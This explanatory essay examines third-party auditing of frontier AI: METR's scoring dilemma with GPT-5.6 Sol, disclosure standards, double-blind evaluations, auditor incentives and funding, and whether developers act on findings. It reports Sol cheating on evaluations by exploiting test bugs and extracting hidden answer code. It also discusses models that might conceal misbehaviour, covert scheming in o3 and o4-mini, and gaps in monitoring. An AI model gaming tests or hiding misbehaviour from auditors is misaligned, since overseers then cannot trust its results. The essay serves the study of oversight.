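In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found uncertainty that no single confidence interval could express. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do a software task that the model can complete 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not describe how long the model can run without stopping.

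Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using strategies that the tasks prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. The comparisons in the first and last rows below come from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

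| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a reader might believe from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol can handle work that takes a person nearly two weeks |
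| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the tests' reliable range | Sol can handle work that takes a person nearly seven weeks |

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 75% if the auditor excludes those six tasks. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. Repeating the tests wouldn't settle which rule is right.

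Dropping the attempts can bias the result, because it leaves only four tasks, which may not be typical of the ten. When METR dropped attempts, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was more than five years of full-time work.

The rules are useful for different questions. A company deciding whether to give Sol a project should care how often Sol does the work as instructed, so counting cheating as failure makes sense. That rule may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates Sol's ability, because finding the answer in hidden code is much easier than working it out.

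METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its standard method and told the truth, but readers would have relied on a number that METR did not trust.

A wide range can still be useful if every value in it supports the same decision. METR earlier estimated that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. A regulator could probably have accepted that judgement at either end of the range. For Sol, the right decision would be very different at 5 hours than at 11,400 hours.

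### A finding that a regulator could use

METR still reached a conclusion about Sol. It believed that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the best in existence, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR published both the reasoning and the three estimates, but a busy official might remember only the first number. A version written for that official could put the judgement first:

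> Sol is probably not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and would probably not fully automate AI research. This judgement rests on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The time-horizon test did not give a usable result, because Sol cheated too often. The estimate is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the auditor leaves those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. These figures are not reliable enough to rank Sol or to decide whether it has crossed a safety threshold. Repeating the test with the known loopholes closed would narrow the range. Sol's cheating is itself a finding. OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on its non-public information.

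"Probably" is the weakest word in this draft because METR's post gives no probability for its judgement, and a regulator might reasonably accept a 5% chance of error but not a 30% chance. An auditor that can't defend a number can at least say what would change its mind, such as an estimate above 100 hours in a test with the loopholes closed.

The last paragraph of the draft matters because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material. It also says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, but it still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

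An auditor that reports how often a model cheats should explain in advance what a lower rate in a later model could mean, and what evidence would show whether that model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that tracked only the rate of cheating would take the same drop as good news. METR thinks that distinguishing real improvement from concealment would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

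### The context that reports leave out

The strength of a finding also depends on facts about the audit. "We found no dangerous capability" is weak evidence after four days of testing through a public interface, and much stronger after two months with access to the model's raw reasoning. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard summary of such facts, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. They identified six kinds of context from 25 earlier papers and refined the list through interviews with experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

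| Kind of context | What the report should explain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they tested and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| Method | How they tested it and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, and how much time, money and computing they had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose them, how, and who paid them | 0.15 |
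| Review and communication | Independent checks, a way to correct errors, and a summary for non-specialists | 1.10 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and none covered it comprehensively. Seventeen gave no information about how the auditors were chosen or paid. The three that did all came from developers, so the outside evaluators in the sample, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, scored zero on the item that bears most directly on their independence.

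An audit card should also justify the auditor's choices and state its assumptions and limitations. Eighteen reports acknowledged limitations, 10 of them only minimally, and 12 reports stated assumptions. Overall averages varied even within one company, ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents.

These scores measure how fully a report described the audit, not how good the audit was. An auditor could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed its work. The sample was small, and many of the documents were developers' own accounts of their models, so the averages are only a rough guide to outside auditing.

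None of METR's three reports in the survey disclosed anything about integrity, and only one gave even minimal information about access. Some later reports disclose more. METR's post on Sol opens with OpenAI's right of approval and lists the versions of the model METR could use. Its report on the Hugging Face attack also covered payment. But METR has been unusually open about its terms, and even its progress has been uneven, since the terms of its summer pilot at OpenAI kept it from disclosing redactions.

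Governments have begun to set expectations too. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, published a best-practice guide for third-party evaluators. Under the Canadian guide, part of a series by the network's members, evaluators should state at least the purpose, method, exact model and settings, limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. That would address much of the gap on integrity, but the list has no separate item for the auditor's access, the second-worst item in the survey.

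ISED would also vary the detail by audience. Developers may need to know exactly how an attack worked, trusted government bodies can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get a description that doesn't help attackers. This works only if every version gives the same conclusion with the same confidence. If an auditor told the developer that the monitor "missed every handover" but told the public that it "could be strengthened", the public would be getting a different finding, not just less detail.

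### One grade or a full description

Customers and insurers comparing 20 AI products won't read 20 long reports, but they can use a single grade for each. A C also gives a company a clear reason to improve, while a full description is easier to ignore.

But a grade can make a trivial difference look large. If an A requires a miss rate of 15% or less, a monitor that misses 29 of 194 staged acts would get an A and one that misses 30 would get a B, even though the confidence interval for each miss rate is about ten percentage points wide.

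A grade can also hide the most important difference between two monitors. Suppose both miss 15% of staged acts, but one misses them at random and the other misses every act that one agent hands to another. They would get the same grade, but a sentence describing the pattern of misses would show the difference.

For AI security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning goes further, arguing that no existing test can support a rating. BIML (2026) recommends using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks. Gary McGraw, one of its researchers, calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer" because it can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. The institute also cites UC Berkeley research showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Sol's results suggest that a model may find such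 exploits on its own.

A reasonable compromise is to give a short verdict on each claim, as Apollo's claim-based reports do, and then describe the pattern of failures and the uncertainty. The possible verdicts should include "could not determine", so that an auditor in METR's position does not have to grade a model it was unable to measure. Verdicts should also lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose. For the invented monitor, one such assumption might be that the developer has not given its agents a new way to communicate.

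### Confidence in an audit is not safety

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the developer tells them. The scope also widens, from mostly assessing a particular system to examining the whole company, including its systems, internal processes and the full range of risks.

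AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the developer serious enough to affect their findings.

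Readers could easily mistake these levels for safety ratings. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the proposal, includes a chart that labels the levels from limited to very high. If a developer advertised "very high assurance", many customers would think its model was very safe. Anthropic has also used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, where higher numbers indicate more dangerous models and stricter safeguards. A reader who confused ASL-3 with AAL-3 would mistake a statement about a model's danger for one about the quality of an audit.

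A higher assurance level makes a failure more credible, as well as a pass, so a customer should be more worried by a failure at AAL-2 than by one at AAL-1. If a monitor is as likely to be sound as not before the audit, failing an audit that is right 70% of the time still leaves a 30% chance that it is sound. Failing an audit that is right 90% of the time leaves a 10% chance.

Auditors can reduce the confusion by always printing the level with the finding it applies to. They could write, for example, "The monitor failed to detect handovers between agents. We have AAL-2 confidence in this finding." Readers are much more likely to misread "The developer achieved AAL-2," and an audit agreement could prohibit the developer from using such wording in its advertising.

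### What a double-blind test established

Readers can also mistake a secure test for a favourable result. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The setup was meant to prevent Google from seeing the prompts and AVERI from seeing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

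Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how both sides kept their secrets. The test ran in an enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud company running the machine cannot read it. The procedure had four main steps:

1. The chip signed a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
2. AVERI and Google could compare the fingerprint with the one they expected, and each approved the code before it ran.
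3. The prompts and the model's weights entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The model answered the prompts, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The signed fingerprint is called hardware attestation, which is different from a developer attesting to a fact. It gave AVERI good evidence that a genuine chip was running particular software and not a substitute. It could not show that all of the software was trustworthy.

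In the full design, either party may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not meet that condition without a large engineering effort, so some of its proprietary code ran without inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, because each build uses private signing keys.

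The third gap is probably the most important for an audit. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would clearly be better.

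*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be more careful to write that Google could not have read the prompts unless the uninspected code leaked them, the verification failed or the hardware had a flaw. There is no sign that any of these happened, but AVERI's confidence depended partly on trusting Google, and readers cannot tell that from the original wording.

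A fingerprint of the software also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google offers to customers. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a related system that would let users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model. A similar system could connect a test like AVERI's to the product people use.

The method looks practical. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test of the same model, on harmful content in Singapore's context, using its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Trask and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, put the computing overhead below 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

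According to MINT Research's account of AVERI's pilot report, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative and small-scale quantitative results, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore can't tell from the pilot whether Gemini is safe. Google can truthfully say that its model underwent the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, even if the model answered many of the prompts badly. An auditor that publishes only the method of such a test should say in the first paragraph that it is not publishing a verdict on the model.

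## Whether an auditor paid by the developer reports accurately

Careful wording helps readers only if the auditor reports what it found. Developers choose their auditors, often pay them, and decide what the auditors can see. Any of these powers can bias a report, even if no one asks the auditor to lie.

### How fees and access can tilt a report

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want to ban payments tied to findings, but a developer could still decide whether to renew an auditor's contract. Suppose it renews yearly contracts after 90% of favourable reports and 60% of unfavourable ones. An auditor that is renewed and keeps reporting favourably can expect about ten more years of work. An unfavourable report lowers the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, so it costs the auditor about three years' profit on average, even though the contract does not link pay to findings.

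A large firm with many clients could absorb the loss of one, but most AI auditors are small. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor may worry that clients will stop hiring it after an unfavourable report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also describes personal ties. Some auditors come from AI companies and hold shares they can't sell for some time, and others may later take jobs at a company they assessed.

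An auditor that refuses the developer's money still faces some of this pressure. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. The article also reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence from Anthropic because of its ties to the company's investors and staff.

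CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic now grants auditors. Auditors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

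SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from writing a review that Anthropic likes, while Anthropic can still stop it from publishing. Anthropic could reduce this temptation by announcing the criteria for moving up a tier in advance and letting an outsider decide whether an auditor has met them.

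### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, in western India. The state's High Court had introduced yearly environmental audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in wastewater and air emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

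The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements they reported.

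Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
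- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did.

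| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for regulators, because they can change the terms auditors work under much more easily than they can make auditors more honest.

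Pollution also fell, but this effect was less clear. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

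The trial introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The accuracy bonus probably had a separate effect, since reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

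### What carries over to frontier AI

Gujarat already had licensed auditors, compulsory rotation and penalties for false reports. Several proposals for AI auditing rely on similar measures, but the trial suggests these measures may achieve little if developers still choose and pay the auditor and nobody repeats the tests.

Random assignment is harder with few auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were available to measure the same standard pollutants. Frontier AI audits require different kinds of expertise, so a draw from all auditors could assign biologists to test a monitoring system. An independent body could instead draw from the three or four organisations qualified for each kind of audit. Even a draw between two would stop a developer from picking the more lenient one. But Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, whereas a developer in a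 voluntary scheme can pull out if it dislikes the auditor drawn.

Back-checks could work for tests that a second team can repeat. Suppose the auditor of the invented monitor recorded 6 of the 194 staged acts as caught when the monitor had missed them. A second team that repeated 40 randomly chosen tests would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one false entry. The developer would need to save a copy of the monitor and its settings, because a repair between the two audits would make an honest auditor look dishonest.

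A frontier AI auditor is more likely to choose an easy test or soften the wording of a finding than to falsify a number. Repeating the same test would not expose an easy choice of test or softened wording, so the second team should also be free to design a few tests of its own and to read the evidence behind the auditor's main judgements. There are perhaps a dozen major audits a year, so a funder could afford to check part of every audit instead of checking only one in five.

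### Why a certifier may reveal very little

An auditor can also serve its own interests without lying, by choosing how much to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose again that safeguard quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that customers pay a developer an amount equal to the quality they expect. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a developer buys one only if it raises what customers pay by more than the fee. The certifier then earns the most by charging 0.25. The half of developers with the better safeguards pay this fee, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per developer, counting those who don't buy.

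Now suppose the certifier certifies every developer that meets a trivial standard, and customers assume the worst about any developer without a certificate. Every developer will then pay up to 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier earns four times as much, but customers learn almost nothing, because a certified safeguard could be anywhere from barely working to excellent.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is a bare statement that a review occurred. Developers gain more from such a statement as the public grows more suspicious of those without one. A nonprofit auditor doesn't set its fees to maximise profit, but if vague reports keep every developer willing to take part, it may have a similar reason to say little.

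*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that Lizzeri's result holds even if the certifier can be bribed, because nobody needs to bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing. But the result depends on product quality being fixed. If producers can improve their products, the certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to do so. In a model of that kind, *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier leads sellers to provide better quality, though not as good as they would if buyers had full information. This model is closer to AI, where developers can repair their safeguards.

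*Coarse Grades* points out that in the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label for large appliances gives their expected energy use and cost. Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies products on a pass/fail basis, typically keeps the exact test results confidential. A law that requires an AI audit should therefore also specify what the auditor must publish.

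Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. The outcomes probably differ because certifiers in Lizzeri's model compete over how much of the truth to reveal, whereas auditors in Gujarat could invent readings and plants chose their auditors. More auditors will therefore improve reporting only if somebody checks their work and developers can't hire the most lenient.

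### Paying auditors to catch unsafe behaviour

Paying auditors a bounty for each serious problem they find would give them a reason to look harder, but it could also destroy the market for good audits. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants careful auditing but can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. In the model, careful auditing costs more than it earns. AI companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to work safely, and some work safely only if the auditor is good.

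Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful audit costs the auditor 1 and catches unsafe behaviour half the time, and that the government pays 4 for each catch. When companies are unsafe, a careful auditor earns an average of 1 per audit after costs, while a careless one catches nothing and earns 0. Companies then notice the careful auditors and start to behave safely. Careful auditors now have nothing to catch, so they lose 1 per audit and give up, and the companies can go back to being unsafe.

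Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. In the same example, a careful auditor of a company that now behaves safely would receive 4 and keep 3. A careless auditor's client would behave unsafely, and if the government later discovered half of such failures, the auditor would average 2. Careful work pays better as long as the government discovers more than a quarter of the failures, so the scheme needs officials who can monitor the industry themselves.

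Gujarat's accuracy bonus had the same advantage, because auditors earned as much for an accurate reading at a clean plant as at a dirty one. This kind of bonus might even satisfy the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories, since it depends on whether a finding is right, not on whether it is favourable. Paying auditors for each problem they find would clearly break the signatories' rule.

Bova et al. start with a model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. They find that cutting the auditors to about 10 makes no difference, but that cutting the companies to about 10 weakens the benefits of paying auditors. Frontier AI has fewer leading developers than that. They also assume a government strong enough to force every company to use an auditor and to slow down those that auditors catch. They warn that where the risks are low, good auditing may slow companies for little benefit.

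### A simulation of the whole market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study effects that spread beyond one auditor and one company. The simulation contains six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models play the institutions and decide each month how to spend money or respond to incidents, while in others those decisions follow fixed rules.

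Their case study compares public tests with tests the evaluator keeps private. Keeping tests private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The gap arises even when the evaluator is honest, because companies invest in whatever raises their scores, and the tests reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need. An honest auditor can therefore still mislead readers if developers learn to optimize for its tests.

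Dave and colleagues mention that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when developers pay them, and they list the effects of evaluator independence among the questions that are hard to study without simulation. They use their simulation to generate hypotheses to test rather than forecasts. They ran it less often with language models than with fixed rules, and use the language-model runs mainly to see how the simulated institutions reason. If such a run showed a captured evaluator doing little harm, it would be weak evidence that capture is harmless, because a language model told to play a regulator or an auditor may not respond to money as a real one would. The Gujarat trial should count for much more, even though it concerns a different industry.

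### Who should pay

Anthropic pays an auditor, Accenture, directly but says this arrangement should not be permanent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying it would fund Accenture's work itself because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had proposed such funding in June.

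In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said evaluators need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is so large that losing its contract with Anthropic would not threaten it, though the loss could hurt Faculty, the unit that does the work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with leading developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want auditors to have no other significant business with those developers. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can also work for Anthropic's rivals, which would reduce its dependence on Anthropic but not on the industry.

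Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million for each top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the auditors. A developer that rents most of its computing would pay little under this formula, so total spending on AI might be a fairer basis.

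Who chooses the auditor matters more than whether developers pool their payments. If developers paid into a shared fund but each still picked its own auditor, lenient auditors would still win business. The Gujarat trial supports a fund that assigns auditors, but the researchers raised the money for that fund, and the polluting plants did not contribute. The trial therefore did not test whether companies that jointly pay for a fund would press it to hire lenient auditors. A compulsory levy would help limit that pressure, because no developer could threaten to stop paying.

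Government funding would end the industry's control over auditors' budgets, but it would expose auditors to political pressure, and a legislature could end their work in a single budget. A multi-year grant to an independent body would be safer than annual payments from a department that also promotes the industry.

LawAI objects to letting developers select and pay their own verifiers and would instead require them to buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a dangerous flaw might have to pay for the damage, so it would have a direct interest in an accurate audit. But the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. With a $1 billion limit, an insurer would pay only 2% of the damage from a $50 billion accident, so it would have too little reason to investigate the worst risks. Insurers also have no obvious reason to publish what they find. Koivula and Tlaie favour lower premiums for developers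 that undergo credible audits, but acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure because they are systemic and global, and that the approach depends on strong liability laws.

Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and Fathom favour the licensing model behind the FRONTIER Act. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors that depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Oversight is a sensible answer, but Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they could, at least in theory, lose their certification. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which is closer to the Gujarat trial's back-checks. It would have the power to revoke accreditation and be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They would also standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for favourable auditors, require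 auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry.

Philanthropy already pays for some of the most prominent auditing work. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. METR therefore doesn't need fees, and it planned to use its own money for its pilot at Anthropic. But donors can lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support the whole field. Donors may also have views about AI or investments in it, so an auditor should disclose its main donors as well as its corporate clients.

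None of these funding sources gives an auditor access to the developer. Even if a fund paid METR in full, a developer could still prefer to admit someone else. Any funder should therefore make its money conditional on agreed access and let an independent body choose the auditor. Before any law requires this, developers could name several auditors they would trust with their secrets and let that body choose among them for each audit.

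## Whether anyone acts on findings that bind no one

Even a well-funded auditor with full access must rely on the developer to fix the weaknesses it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues on 18 November 2026, counts how often developers have visibly acted on outsiders' findings.

### What the researchers counted

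The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classed 211 as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and describe a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using those standards makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding because it disagrees with an outsider's definition of a hazard.

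Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers counted a company as having responded to one of these findings only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk. The researchers found qualifying responses to 25 of the 179 findings and none to the other 154 (86%).

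The developer of the hypothetical monitor could fail this test by repairing the gap without telling anyone, announcing "improvements to monitoring" with no details, or describing the repair in full without mentioning the auditor. It could also fail by crediting the auditor but fixing only a small part of the problem.

The Belfer Center researchers also looked for effects on public policy and documented some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action. The rarity of binding action probably reflects the law as much as officials' interest in the findings, since few governments in those years had the power to order a developer to change a model.

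### What the 86% can and cannot mean

The study does not count private fixes, however good. If developers quietly fixed none of the 154 findings, they acted on 14% of the significant ones. If they fixed half, they acted on 57%, and if they fixed them all, on 100%. The study's data fit every figure in that range, so it can measure public accountability but not inaction. The study rightly concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify.

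A finding might have no recorded response for other reasons. The developer may have replaced the model before anyone asked for a fix, or may have believed the finding was wrong. An academic may have published a result without sending it to the developer. Several findings may also concern the same weakness, so that one announcement, or the lack of one, is counted more than once.

Developers don't consistently credit outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that public reporting on outside audits was inconsistent, and that system cards (the documents developers publish about a new model) often mentioned evaluators only in general terms. A developer that names an auditor shows that it listens, but also admits that it missed a flaw. Because developers have reasons both to give credit and to withhold it, readers can infer little from a missing credit about whether the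 developer fixed the flaw.

Disputes over how the findings were coded matter much less than private repairs. Whether a mitigation is "proportionate" is a judgement, and another team might have accepted some responses that this team rejected. But the other team would have to reclassify 65 of the 154 findings to bring the share without a response below half.

The 25 documented responses also call for some caution, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The sample leaves out findings that auditors gave only to developers. Developers might fix those more often, since the auditor is usually in touch with the engineers, or less often, since nobody else is waiting for a response.

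### Repairs on the record

METR's three weeks at Anthropic show how such a count can miss a real repair. METR (2026) reported in March that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, some since patched, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff. It published more detail in May.

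Anthropic acted on at least one finding, fixing a bug within a day. But the public record of that fix comes from the auditor, and under the study's definition the company must document the mitigation itself. METR's account also doesn't give the status of each of the other weaknesses, so an outsider can't work out what share of them Anthropic had fixed by any given date.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified the patches. OpenAI's claim may also exclude some findings, since it covers only vulnerabilities that affected production safeguards. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system while the auditors were there, so it might have made some of the improvements anyway, but it says the findings helped it strengthen safeguards during the expansion.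 The public summary appeared on 22 October, too late for the Belfer Center sample, which ends in August.

Developers can give public credit without putting users at risk. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI, the US government's testing centre, with finding two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and describes rapid feedback loops for resolving such problems. OpenAI published it in September, about two months after the joint work in July. Working with a government agency reflects well on OpenAI, though, and the company might be slower to credit a small nonprofit that had embarrassed it.

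Some responses to findings are hard to classify even with all the facts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about anti-scheming rules before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

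This work is specific and public, and it names the outside partner. But OpenAI presented it as an early method stress-tested on versions of the models, which is different from fixing the product customers use. One coder might record it as a model change and another as research. Separate categories for "tried in an experiment" and "in use" would avoid this disagreement.

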